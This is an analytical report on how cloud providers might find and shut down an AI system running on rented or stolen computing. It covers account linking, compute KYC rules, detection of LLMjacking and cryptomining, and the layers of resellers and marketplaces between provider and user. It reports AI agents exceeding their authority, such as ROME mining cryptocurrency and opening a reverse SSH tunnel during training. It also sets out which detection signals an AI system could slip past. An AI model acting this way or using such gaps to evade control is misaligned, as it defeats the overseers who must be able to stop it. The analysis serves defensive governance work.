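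Combining weak signals can help link accounts. If one pair of unrelated accounts in 1,000 shares one feature and one in 10,000 shares another, only one in 10 million should share both, provided the features are independent. Often they aren't independent. For example, two students may have the same network address, machine image and working hours because they are taking the same course.

The best way to reduce false links is to start with an account already known to be involved. A provider with a million accounts then has only 999,999 comparisons to make, and a rule that errs once in a million would produce about one false match, which an investigator could check by hand. Account linking should therefore work much better as a follow-up to a good abuse report than as a search of the whole customer base.

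### Clusters that AI companies have found

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to help promote and debug a social media monitoring tool. The accounts wrote in Chinese and were active during Chinese business hours. A great many innocent people fit that description, but OpenAI could also read what the accounts were working on.

Anthropic reported a much larger case in February 2026. It attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it accused of using Claude's replies to improve their own models. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. In DeepSeek's case, the signals linking the accounts included shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned.

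These cases show that companies can link very large groups of accounts, but a cloud provider could probably do less. Both companies ran the model and could examine the requests, which a provider renting out virtual machines often can't do. Companies also can't report the clusters they miss, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from published bans.

### Where identity checks for computing came from

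Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify their clients and later used them to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI computing to run similar checks on their customers. Microsoft had already called for something like this.

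Under the proposal, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, its tax number, the names of its directors, and the identities of the people who ultimately own or control it (its beneficial owners). The provider would check these details against government registries and monitor the customer's computing use. The checks would apply only above a threshold, initially set at about the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold so that providers could complete the checks before a customer reached it.

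Egan and Heim expected customers to try to avoid the threshold, because some bank customers had done the same. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split large sums across days or accounts to avoid this, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to look for "a single entity acting as multiple customers", and thought that providers probably did some of this already to enforce their terms. KYC would help by exposing shared owners, though shell companies can hide them.

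The banking precedent also suggests that a legal duty is not enough. Regulators barely enforced the US reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, but customers' efforts to evade it also increased.

Egan and Heim also considered an AI agent that acquires computing for itself, for example to make copies of itself. They wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity. An agent would then have to borrow or steal an identity, or get a person or company to rent for it. But if the check applied only above a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, an agent renting two GPUs would be exempt too.

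### What US law requires

As of July 2026, US regulations had no general requirement that cloud providers verify their customers' identities, although the government had been working on one for more than five years.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. The department published its proposal three years later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Its definition of a customer identification programme, reproduced in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, would have required providers to collect identifying information about customers generally and verify the identities of foreign ones. Collecting information from all customers makes sense because a provider can't tell which ones are foreign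 without asking.

The proposal would have changed Part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which became Part 791 in July 2024. On 16 July 2026, eCFR's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, a continuously updated online version of the regulations, listed sections in Part 791 on reviewing transactions, penalties and connected vehicles, but none on identifying cloud customers.

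The 2021 order behind the proposal is still in effect. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), dated 24 March, continued the national emergency on which the order rests and listed the order among the measures taken. According to the notice, a January 2025 order revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI. The 2023 order had called for providers to report when foreign customers trained very large models, and for foreign resellers to identify their own customers.

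Export controls have begun to require some of the same knowledge. They restrict sales of advanced chips to China and certain other countries, but for years they did not stop companies there from renting the same chips elsewhere. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion that renting out computing was not an export.

*House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. The bill also needs the Senate's approval. The same month, the department revised its licensing policy for chip exports to China. One condition in the rule, published in the Federal Register, is that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

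A broader rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another listed country. Data centres already providing significant computing to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

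The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as a unit.

To comply with the rule, a data centre will in practice have to find out who owns its large customers. This helps with account linking because it may reveal that two subsidiaries with different names have the same parent. But the rule is about the customer's nationality and large amounts of computing, so it gives a provider little reason to investigate someone renting a single machine.

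### Detecting a workload split across accounts

Anyone enforcing a legal threshold has to consider developers who split their work to stay below it. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect this even if a developer used several accounts or providers. They reasoned through scenarios to test the argument but did not test it on real customers.

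Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each workload, the provider estimates the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. If all three are high, or the customer declares it, the workload counts as training. If only one or two are high, it counts as potential training.
2. For each customer, the provider adds up the suspicious workloads that ran one after another.
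3. It also adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It combines the two kinds. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or any combined speed exceeds a limit, someone inspects the customer.

The first step uses a lower threshold than the law because it has to catch parts of a training run split across accounts. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴. They accept the false alarms this will cause because very few companies can afford to train a leading model, and inspectors could check them all. They also note that a customer can add fake activity to disguise training but can't remove the computing that training needs.

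The speed limit strengthens the procedure against developers who switch between accounts. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three or four years. For a model that needs 10²⁶ operations, a three-year minimum means a limit of about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 3,000 H100s at the 34 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. If a developer used 50 accounts in turn to finish in 90 days, the active account would have to run at about 12 times the limit, so the provider could flag it without linking it to the other 49.

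If the 50 accounts run at the same time, each does only a fiftieth of the work and may look unremarkable. The procedure takes a single customer's ID as input, so it can add the accounts together only if someone has already linked them to one customer.

Accounts that train one model together normally have to exchange a lot of data at regular intervals, so a provider may be able to link them by looking for that traffic first. Seferis and Fist look for it only in their third step, among workloads they already attribute to one customer. They concede that the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently.

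The argument rests on five assumptions, and they have not aged equally well.

| Assumption | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model | Probably still roughly true for the largest runs, but far more companies can host a finished model |
| Providers record each workload's computing, bandwidth and traffic | Largely true, at least for the coarse measurements this method needs |
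| Providers know their customers' identities | Only partly true; they collect contact and payment details, but US regulations had no general duty to verify them as of July |
| Providers report large workloads to one another or to a regulator | The 2023 US order that called for some of these reports is no longer in force |
| The developer wants the model within about 18 months | Plausible for a new leading model, but irrelevant to someone running a finished one |

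Seferis and Fist treat the third assumption as met, writing that providers are "already required" to verify identities. That doesn't match the US regulations. Without verified identities, reports from different providers are much harder to combine, because the same developer can appear under a different name in each.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggested partly making up for the missing reports by having providers tell the government every six months how much computing they had sold to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might be a sign of structuring, though it wouldn't show which customers were responsible. Competition law may also limit what rival providers can tell one another directly.

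On balance, Seferis and Fist make a good case that a developer would struggle to hide the training of a leading model from providers that verified identities and shared reports. Their argument doesn't apply to finding a finished model. Two H100s running for 90 days would reach only about 1/200 of even the lower threshold, so providers following the procedure would have no reason to examine them.

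### Accounts that belong to someone else

KYC and most payment signals rely on the assumption that the person paying for an account is the one using it, which is false when a system runs on stolen accounts. If an intruder controls 30 accounts belonging to 30 businesses, the provider may have verified every customer correctly and still find no single payer, because each account has its own owner, card and phone number.

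Borrowed computing can be even harder to link to an operator. The agent on Modal's servers ran inside a customer's workload, so it didn't need its own account there. OpenAI's agents also used four accounts on four outside services, so each company could have found only one of them, even with a perfect search of its own customers.

Behaviour can still connect stolen accounts at the same provider. The intruder may sign in to several from one device, start the same private machine image in each, or send data between them. These signals could be clearer than usual, because 30 unrelated businesses have no obvious reason to start using the same private image in the same week. A provider that gave most weight to payment and contact details would miss these signals.

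It would also have to interpret the result differently. The cluster would show which accounts the intruder had reached, but they would still belong to 30 separate victims. Suspending them all might stop the system but would also shut down 30 innocent businesses.

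## What stolen cloud accounts show about detection

Cloud providers have long had to deal with intruders in customers' accounts, mostly cryptojackers, who mine cryptocurrency on computers that someone else pays for. LLMjacking is a newer crime in which intruders use stolen credentials to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense. Sysdig, the security company that coined the term, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

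These two crimes have probably given providers more practice than anything else at finding unwanted workloads inside legitimate accounts. Providers can find miners without an abuse report from a victim elsewhere, so they might hope to find a runaway AI system the same way. Whether they could depends on how they detect miners.

### How providers detect mining

A mining program repeats one calculation with different inputs until the result meets a target, which earns coins. This is called proof of work. One machine might wait years for a success, so many miners join a pool, which hands out pieces of the work and shares the reward.

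A mining program has to contact its mining pool to collect work and send back results. Security companies keep lists of pool addresses, and a provider can compare them with its network records. A match is strong evidence of mining, because few other programs need to contact a pool. This check misses pools that nobody has reported yet.

Mining also tends to keep a processor busy day and night. This is unusual for a web server, whose load normally rises and falls with traffic, and even readings taken every five minutes would show it. But scientific simulations and video rendering can produce a similar pattern, so a busy processor is mainly a reason to check further.

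The machines an intruder launches can be another clue. A small web shop with two servers in Frankfurt has little reason to launch a dozen GPUs in São Paulo, and the provider can notice this in its launch records within minutes. Where GPU quotas apply, as on Google Cloud, the intruder may also have to request a larger quota, which gives the provider a chance to ask why.

A mining intrusion can set off several alerts. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents investigate hacked servers. In one scenario, an attacker guesses a server's password and installs a miner. The investigator starts with five alerts: one for the password guessing, one for the miner, one for its outgoing connection and two for changes that would restart the miner. In another scenario, the only two alerts are for a remote-control connection, and neither identifies the changes that would let the intruder return.

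### Scanning memory from the hypervisor

A provider can also look for the mining program itself. In 2022, Google Cloud announced a scanner that does this in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Google started with mining because it had found that intruders used 86 per cent of compromised cloud instances for that purpose.

Google Cloud's scanner, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, is part of the hypervisor and examines each instance's memory from outside. The customer doesn't have to install anything, so an intruder has no program inside the instance to switch off. The scanner recognises cryptocurrency miners by patterns in memory, such as the fixed numbers that proof-of-work calculations use. The Chinese edition of the manual, *使用 Virtual Machine Threat Detection*, also lists a check for the hashes of mining programs. One miner can trigger both checks,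 and the scanner merges everything it finds from one source in a day into a single report.

The scans are periodic, so they could miss an instance that exists for only a few minutes, and they can't read confidential machines. According to Google Cloud, scanning is on by default for organisations with the Premium version of its security product, and customers can turn it off. Customers read the results in that product. Like flow logs, memory scanning is therefore most likely to protect a careful customer whose account someone else has broken into. Google could scan other customers' machines for its own purposes, but that would raise the privacy objections that led Microsoft not to read its customer's data.

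### Stolen access to AI models

An LLMjacker often needs only a stolen key for a managed model service. With it, the intruder can send requests to a model the provider is already running, and the victim is charged for them. The provider then has no new machine to scan and no mining pool traffic to look for.

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins that Google's Mandiant division investigated this year. The victims included banks, shops, and technology and transport companies on three continents. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the intruders switched on AI services the victim had never used. Google advises companies to treat this as a critical security incident.

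Google also found a growing trade in stolen access. Services it calls "LLM mixers" pool stolen keys and sell access through them. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) reports that one service offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. The researchers linked this service to someone who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

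That is at least 17 calls a second. However, the charges may have taken longer than eight hours to build up. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google as putting losses at more than $100,000 a day in individual incidents and describing totals that reached $1 million "before access was revoked".

Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen similar losses. In some of its cases, criminals found exposed keys and built them into a resale service within minutes. The software behind these services can rotate between keys, so revoking one stops the charges to that victim but may barely interrupt the buyers' access. If a buyer were running an AI agent, the agent could keep running on another victim's key.

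### Who notices first

In the published LLMjacking cases, the customer usually notices first, often because of the bill. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in a day on Claude models, which the agency learned from its credit card rather than from AWS.

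Cost was also the signal in a case where no account was stolen. In May 2026, an operator gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly launched copies of the whole setup. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month machine would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, after a card charge of $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the charge to $1,894.

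Members of the DN42 network had noticed the agent earlier. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, recounts that it introduced itself on the network's code-hosting site on 9 May, explained its plan and mentioned its AWS key. Members soon began discussing whether it would scan their machines. They knew what the agent intended to do but couldn't see how much it was costing. AWS could see the machines it was hosting for the customer, but had no reason to think they were unwanted.

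The table adds cases from KPMG, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), and *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Case | Cause | Charges | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-person agency on AWS | Stolen keys | $14,000 | One day |
| Three-person team in Mexico on Google Cloud | Stolen key | More than $82,000, against a usual $180 a month | 48 hours |
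| Scan of DN42 on AWS | The customer's own agent | $6,531 | About a day |
| Financial company's accounting agent | A faulty record sent the agent into a loop | About $50,000 | Under an hour |
| Amazon's own AI coding project | Unplanned use of Claude | $1.8 million | Nearly five months |

These cases probably make providers look worse at detection than they are, because an intrusion that a provider stops after ten minutes costs very little and rarely makes the news. Nobody has published a count of how often providers notice an intrusion before customers do. Providers may well do better with mining, which they can detect by its traffic or its traces in memory.

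### Why spending alerts arrive late

Customers can set an alert for when their spending passes a chosen limit. At AWS, these alerts rely on billing data, which can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use. The log of launches and model calls shows new activity within minutes.

A thief running up charges of $100,000 a day adds about $700 to the bill in ten minutes. An alert based on the activity log that arrives within those ten minutes could therefore save a victim more than $99,000 compared with one that takes a full day. For this reason, InfoQ recommends watching for launches and model calls, with spending alerts as a backup.

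Even ten minutes can be too slow. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, describes an LLMjacking campaign in May that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. SiliconANGLE reports that the requests continued until throttling, an automatic cap on the request rate, took effect. Such a cap works without anyone deciding whether the customer is genuine.

There had been earlier chances to catch the attacker. Business Standard (2026) reports that the service at first refused access to the models, and that the attacker then gained broader permissions and completed the steps needed to unlock them. A provider could treat that sequence as a warning, especially in an account that has never used AI. This would be harder on AWS's model service, because AWS removed a separate switch for model access in 2025 and left all models on by default.

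Unit 42 warns that attackers with a privileged account can also remove the customer's spending limits and disable its usage alerts. A limit that only the provider can raise should therefore be more dependable.

Spending data can also be wrong. On 17 July 2026, a pricing error at AWS produced estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) mentions a customer who had spent $0.19 the previous month and received an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion. AWS found the cause within 90 minutes but expected the corrections to take until the next day. A provider that automatically suspended every account with a sudden jump in estimated spending could have shut down many innocent customers.

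### ROME, an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a coding agent from a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that ROME began mining cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning, a training method that has an agent attempt tasks and strengthens whatever worked.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

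The researchers then compared the firewall alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started these actions itself. It had used GPUs intended for training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside computer can control the machine, although its tasks required neither.

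Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected the problem first in this case, but its alerts didn't show that an AI agent was responsible. The team worked that out from its own training logs, which a cloud provider normally wouldn't have. If the same alerts had involved a customer who didn't want to investigate, Alibaba Cloud could have disconnected the servers and believed it had stopped an ordinary hacker.

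Detection was also easier because ROME's unauthorised activity was mining. If the agent had used the same GPUs to run a copy of itself, there would have been no mining traffic to recognise, although the tunnel and the probing of the internal network might still have set off the firewall.

### Which lessons apply to AI systems

Cryptocurrency mining is unusually easy for cloud providers to act on because it is rarely legitimate on rented machines. Renting the machines usually costs more than the coins are worth, so mining mostly makes sense for someone who isn't paying. A provider that classifies a workload as mining has therefore nearly established that something is wrong. AI inference, however, is one of the main reasons customers rent accelerators, so even a detector that identified it accurately would mostly flag honest customers.

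The table compares how useful the same signals are likely to be for three kinds of workload. The last column covers an AI system whose operator opened the account.

| Signal | Miner in a stolen account | AI system in a stolen account | AI system in its operator's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with known addresses | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Signature of the program | Strong | Weak, except perhaps for a stolen model | Weak, except perhaps for a stolen model |
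| Jump in spending | Strong for small customers | Strong for small customers | Weak |
| New region, machine type or AI service | Useful | Useful | Weak |
| Unusual use of credentials | Useful | Useful | Mostly absent |

Known addresses help much less with AI because an agent can call the same popular services as everyone else. A customer could instead list the destinations an agent may contact and investigate any contact with others. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers how this would have worked in two real cases. The list could have exposed ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that recorded the destination. It would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents used, because they left their messages in a software repository they already had permission to contact.

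A trained model running on a rented GPU may not need to contact an AI service. According to Techzine, Google found that UNC6508, a hacking group linked to China, runs openly available models on computers it has broken into, so the companies that sell access to models can't see its requests. The provider renting out those computers may then be the only company besides the victim that could notice the activity.

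Memory signatures have a similar problem because honest customers use the same software to run language models. A signature for a stolen model that nobody is allowed to rent out would be far more useful, since any match outside the developer's own accounts would be suspicious. But a scanner built for ordinary memory might miss the model, because its parameters are mostly in GPU memory. Developers also store the same model in different number formats, and a pattern taken from one format wouldn't match another.

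Unusual spending is a better signal, but its value depends on the size of the victim. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, two GPUs cost about $4,300 a month. The three-person agency would notice that immediately, since its usual bill is roughly 300 times smaller. A company that spends $500,000 a month would see a rise of less than 1 per cent. Amazon took months to notice unplanned spending on Claude that averaged around $12,000 a day.

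An intruder may also add nothing to the customer's bill. Many companies run language models on GPU servers they rent by the hour, and some leave those servers open to the internet without a password. According to Techzine, attackers start trying to use such a server within hours after it appears in public scan results. An intruder who uses only the server's spare capacity doesn't change the hourly price, and the server still does the kind of work the customer rented it for.

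The way an intruder uses credentials may be the signal that applies most widely, because it doesn't depend on what the intruder wants to run. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* found that people with stolen AWS keys began by checking which services and permissions the keys gave them. In some cases, a key normally used only by programs was suddenly used from a web browser. An AI agent with a stolen key would probably have to make the same checks, though it might not need a browser. These checks happen before any large expense, and the provider can see them without reading the contents of a machine.

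Providers also need to combine these signals across all of a customer's accounts. In one of Google's cases, an attacker kept replacing the short-lived accounts used for the theft. Each account would have shown only part of the activity, but the victim organisation was paying for all of it.

Most of these signals depend on comparing an account's current activity with its past activity. If an operator opens a new account for an AI system and runs two GPUs from the first day, the provider has no earlier activity to compare against, and an operator who pays the bill has no reason to complain about it. If the operator uses a stolen card, the card's owner may eventually dispute the charge, but by then the system could have been running for weeks.

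## Resellers, marketplaces and decentralised networks between provider and user

The operator of an AI system may not have an account with the cloud provider. Many companies rent computers from one business and rent them to someone else, so the owner of a machine may never deal with the person using it. An investigator then has to work out which company knows who the user is, which can see the machine and which can stop it.

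### Who knows the user

The reseller Railway runs its customers' programs and databases partly on Google Cloud and partly on AWS and its own servers. Google has Railway's name and billing details, while Railway has those of its customers.

A provider can hold a reseller responsible for people the provider has never dealt with. The *Terms of Service* of CloudClusters, a small hosting company, require resellers to make sure that all their "sub-users" follow the company's rules. If a sub-user breaks them, CloudClusters has grounds to act against the reseller, but it may still have to ask the reseller who the sub-user is.

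A specialised GPU cloud, often called a neocloud, rents out accelerators that it usually keeps in someone else's building. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) cites a count of just over 100 such companies worldwide. It also cites an average price of $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100 GPUs from a large provider, compared with $34 for a similar one from a GPU cloud.

The GPU cloud normally knows its customer, while the landlord knows only the GPU cloud. But the customer can be another provider. Saari and Wu found that many of the largest GPU clouds provide overflow capacity to the big cloud companies. They cite an estimate that 62 to 77 per cent of the revenue of CoreWeave, the largest GPU cloud, comes from Microsoft contracts and computing for OpenAI. If a Microsoft customer's workload ran on CoreWeave's servers, CoreWeave would control the machine and Microsoft would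 know the user.

A marketplace matches people who own machines with people who want to rent them. The owners on Vast.ai range from professional data centres to individuals with consumer graphics cards. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that renters could see which country a machine was in but not who ran it. Renters could pay by card or in cryptocurrency.

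Vast.ai investigates some of its suppliers. *Security and Compliance at Vast AI* describes checks on the ownership, source of funds and identity of the company's data-centre partners. These checks help establish who owns a machine, but not who is renting it.

The owner and the renter may not have a contract with each other. Under TensorDock's *Terms of Service*, renters deal with the marketplace, and owners sign a separate agreement with it. Under CloudRift's *Terms and Conditions*, buyers rent through websites that CloudRift builds and runs under a data centre's brand, so a victim might complain to the data centre even though CloudRift has the renter's details.

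A decentralised network matches customers with machine owners through shared software instead of a company, and usually takes payment in digital tokens. On Akash, a customer publishes a description of the machine it needs, and owners bid for the job. The software records the agreement on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep copies of. The ledger identifies the customer only by a wallet address, which works like an account number. Anyone can look up what other jobs the same wallet has paid for, which is more than an outsider can learn about an AWS account. But the wallet's owner doesn't have to give a name, and could use a new wallet for each job.

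| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who can see the machine | Who can stop the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller, such as Railway on Google Cloud | The reseller | The provider sees the instance; the reseller sees the customers' programs on it | The reseller can stop one program; the provider can stop the instance or suspend the reseller |
| GPU cloud in a leased building | The GPU cloud, unless its customer is another provider | The GPU cloud; the landlord sees only power, cooling and cables | The GPU cloud; the landlord can cut the power |
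| Marketplace, such as Vast.ai | The marketplace | The machine's owner | The marketplace can end the rental; the owner can switch off the machine |
| Decentralised network, such as Akash | Possibly nobody | The machine's owner | The owner, on that machine only |

The owner of a machine on a marketplace may be able to see more of a workload than AWS can. Renters on Vast.ai run their programs in containers, which are separate compartments within one operating system. The owner controls that operating system, so they may be able to look inside the containers.

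### Following a request through three companies

The SemiAnalysis reviewers' first machine on Vast.ai was in Czechia, and a lookup of its network address suggested one of two hosting companies. Suppose an AI agent attacks a small business from a machine like this, and the machine's owner rents space and a network connection from a hosting company. The business wants someone to stop the agent:

1. The business reports the attacker's address to the hosting company, which finds whose equipment was using it and forwards the report to the machine's owner.
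2. The owner checks which rental was running at the time, and sends the rental number to the marketplace.
3. The marketplace looks up the rental, finds the renter's account and shuts both down.

The victim sends the request to the hosting company, which passes it to a second company, and that company passes it to a third. If each company took a day to respond, the agent would keep running for three days. If each handled nine reports in ten correctly, about 73 per cent of reports (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would lead to the right account.

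Each company also has to convert the identifier it has into one the next company can use. The hosting company starts with an address, but the marketplace needs a rental number. If the owner hasn't kept a record of past rentals, the marketplace may have to search by machine and time instead.

Smaller companies may struggle to identify and isolate a specific customer's workload quickly. BizTechReports' *Neoclouds Not Ready for AI Networking* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which found that 43 per cent of GPU clouds were trying to fill urgent gaps in network engineering and security, and that 46 per cent controlled only small blocks of IPv4 addresses. Having few addresses gives a provider more reason to put several customers behind the same address.

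Any of the three companies could stop the agent's machine without waiting for the others. The hosting company could disconnect the owner's equipment, but this might cut off other renters. The owner could switch off just that machine, but the agent's operator could then rent another from the same marketplace. Only the marketplace can close the renter's account.

A contract may also discourage the owner from acting. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement*, in a version online in May 2025, lets a machine's owner ask to end the contract over a customer's illegal activity only if there is documented evidence. TensorDock then gets 14 days of free access to move customers' data to another supplier. This protects honest renters from suddenly losing their work, but could also help a harmful workload move to a new machine. TensorDock itself can presumably cut off the customer without waiting 14 days.

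### The smallest unit a company can cut off

How precisely a company can isolate a workload depends on the smallest unit it can cut off. In the Czech example, that unit is a network connection for the hosting company, a machine or container for the owner, and a single rental for the marketplace.

A large provider can stop or suspend a customer's resources at several levels. Google Cloud, for example, can stop one instance, suspend a project (a group of resources that a customer manages together) or suspend the customer's whole account. It sends alerts about cryptocurrency mining at the project level and lets customers appeal if it has suspended their resources.

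Programs on Google Cloud can sign in with a service account, an identity for software rather than a person. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that disabling a service account can stop access immediately, but interrupts every workload using it. If an agent has stolen a service account's key, disabling the account will also cut off the legitimate programs that share it.

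A company also has to know which unit contains the workload. Google could stop a single Railway instance, but one instance might be running programs for many Railway customers, and Google would need Railway's help to tell them apart.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than 3 million users, who run about 10 million services, databases and other programs on it. At the worst point of the outage, nobody could reach any of them.

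The timeline comes from Railway's own account, by Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detected failures |
| 22:19 | Railway discovered that Google had suspended its account |
| 22:29 | Google restored access to the account, but the instances stayed off and the disks remained inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Programs on AWS and on Railway's own servers started to become unreachable |
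| 23:54 | All the disks were ready |
| 01:38 | Railway's network was carrying traffic again |
| 04:00 | Customers could manage their programs again |
| 06:14 | The outage ended, by Railway's count |

Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, which can't be exactly right if Railway had already discovered it by then. Either way, Google reversed the suspension in about 20 minutes or less, and the outage lasted about eight hours. Restoring the account didn't restart anything, and the disks, instances and network connections all had to recover separately.

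The outage spread beyond Google Cloud because Railway had designed its network to rely on a system there to locate each program. Once the saved copies of those locations expired, visitors could no longer reach programs on AWS or on Railway's own servers, even though the programs were still running.

An AI agent on one of those servers might have kept working. Khanduri and De Arkland describe only a failure to route traffic to the programs, and an agent doesn't need incoming traffic if it can connect to its model and its targets itself. Someone trying to stop the agent could have assumed the machine had stopped when it was only unreachable.

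Railway says Google suspended its account incorrectly, as part of an automatic action against many accounts, and didn't contact individual customers first. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), Google gave no public explanation. But TechRadar reported, without naming a source, that Google had found a surge in abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users beforehand.

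It isn't clear whether anyone was mining on Railway. If one of its 3 million users had been mining, Google would have seen the activity in Railway's account but might not have known which user was responsible. Suspending the account would have stopped that user and all the others.

Railway has since started to make itself less dependent on Google. It plans to spread its databases across several clouds, keep Google only as a backup, and automatically restart programs elsewhere if one cloud fails. That should protect its customers from another mistaken suspension. It would also make a justified suspension less effective, because an AI system that Google had shut down could restart on AWS moments later. Google would then have to ask Railway to stop it.

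Railway can do this much more precisely than Google, because it can pause a single customer's program, but it can also pause the wrong ones. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes how Railway found a new pattern of abuse on 11 February and wrote a rule to stop it automatically. The rule worked correctly in a trial that only reported what it would have stopped. When Railway switched it on, the rule also shut down legitimate programs and databases, affecting about 3 per cent of services.

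If Railway had as many services then as in May, that was about 300,000. Engineers noticed the problem after 14 minutes and withdrew the rule 9 minutes later, but recovery took until the evening. Meanwhile, Railway's dashboard wrongly showed some of the stopped programs as still active. A company asked to confirm that it has stopped an AI system should therefore check the machine as well as the dashboard.

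A broad suspension can also miss some of what it should stop. agwa.name's *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again* is a first-hand account from SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites. SSLMate connects to its customers' Google Cloud accounts through service accounts in one project. Google repeatedly suspended that project, but one customer's connection kept working every time, and SSLMate doesn't know why. If that connection had belonged to an AI agent, Google could have wrongly believed it had cut the agent off.

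### How well smaller clouds separate their tenants

Cutting off one tenant works only if the tenant can't reach its neighbours' machines. SemiAnalysis tested this isolation on 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026 for its GPU cloud ratings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes what the testers found using publicly known weaknesses.

At one provider, the testers could see 532 machines and other endpoints on a shared network, including some that belonged to other customers. At another, a monitoring dashboard used a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

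The most serious case involved a provider that let tenants share servers and had left its software more than two years out of date. The testers found three possible ways to run commands in another tenant's environment and demonstrated one between two accounts of their own. vCluster, which makes the software the provider used to divide its cluster, responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had set up the software against vCluster's recommendations.

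An AI agent that could do the same would complicate both attribution and isolation. An investigator might trace an attack to the right machine and account but still blame the wrong tenant. Suspending that tenant would leave the agent running in its original account, and suspending the original account might leave a copy running in the neighbour's.

Nanos and colleagues also found providers passing machines from one tenant to the next without reinstalling everything. Many GPU servers have a network card with its own small computer, whose software survives when the provider reinstalls the server. On at least one badly configured machine, a tenant could reach that computer. To be sure it has removed an AI system, a provider may therefore have to clean the card as well as the server.

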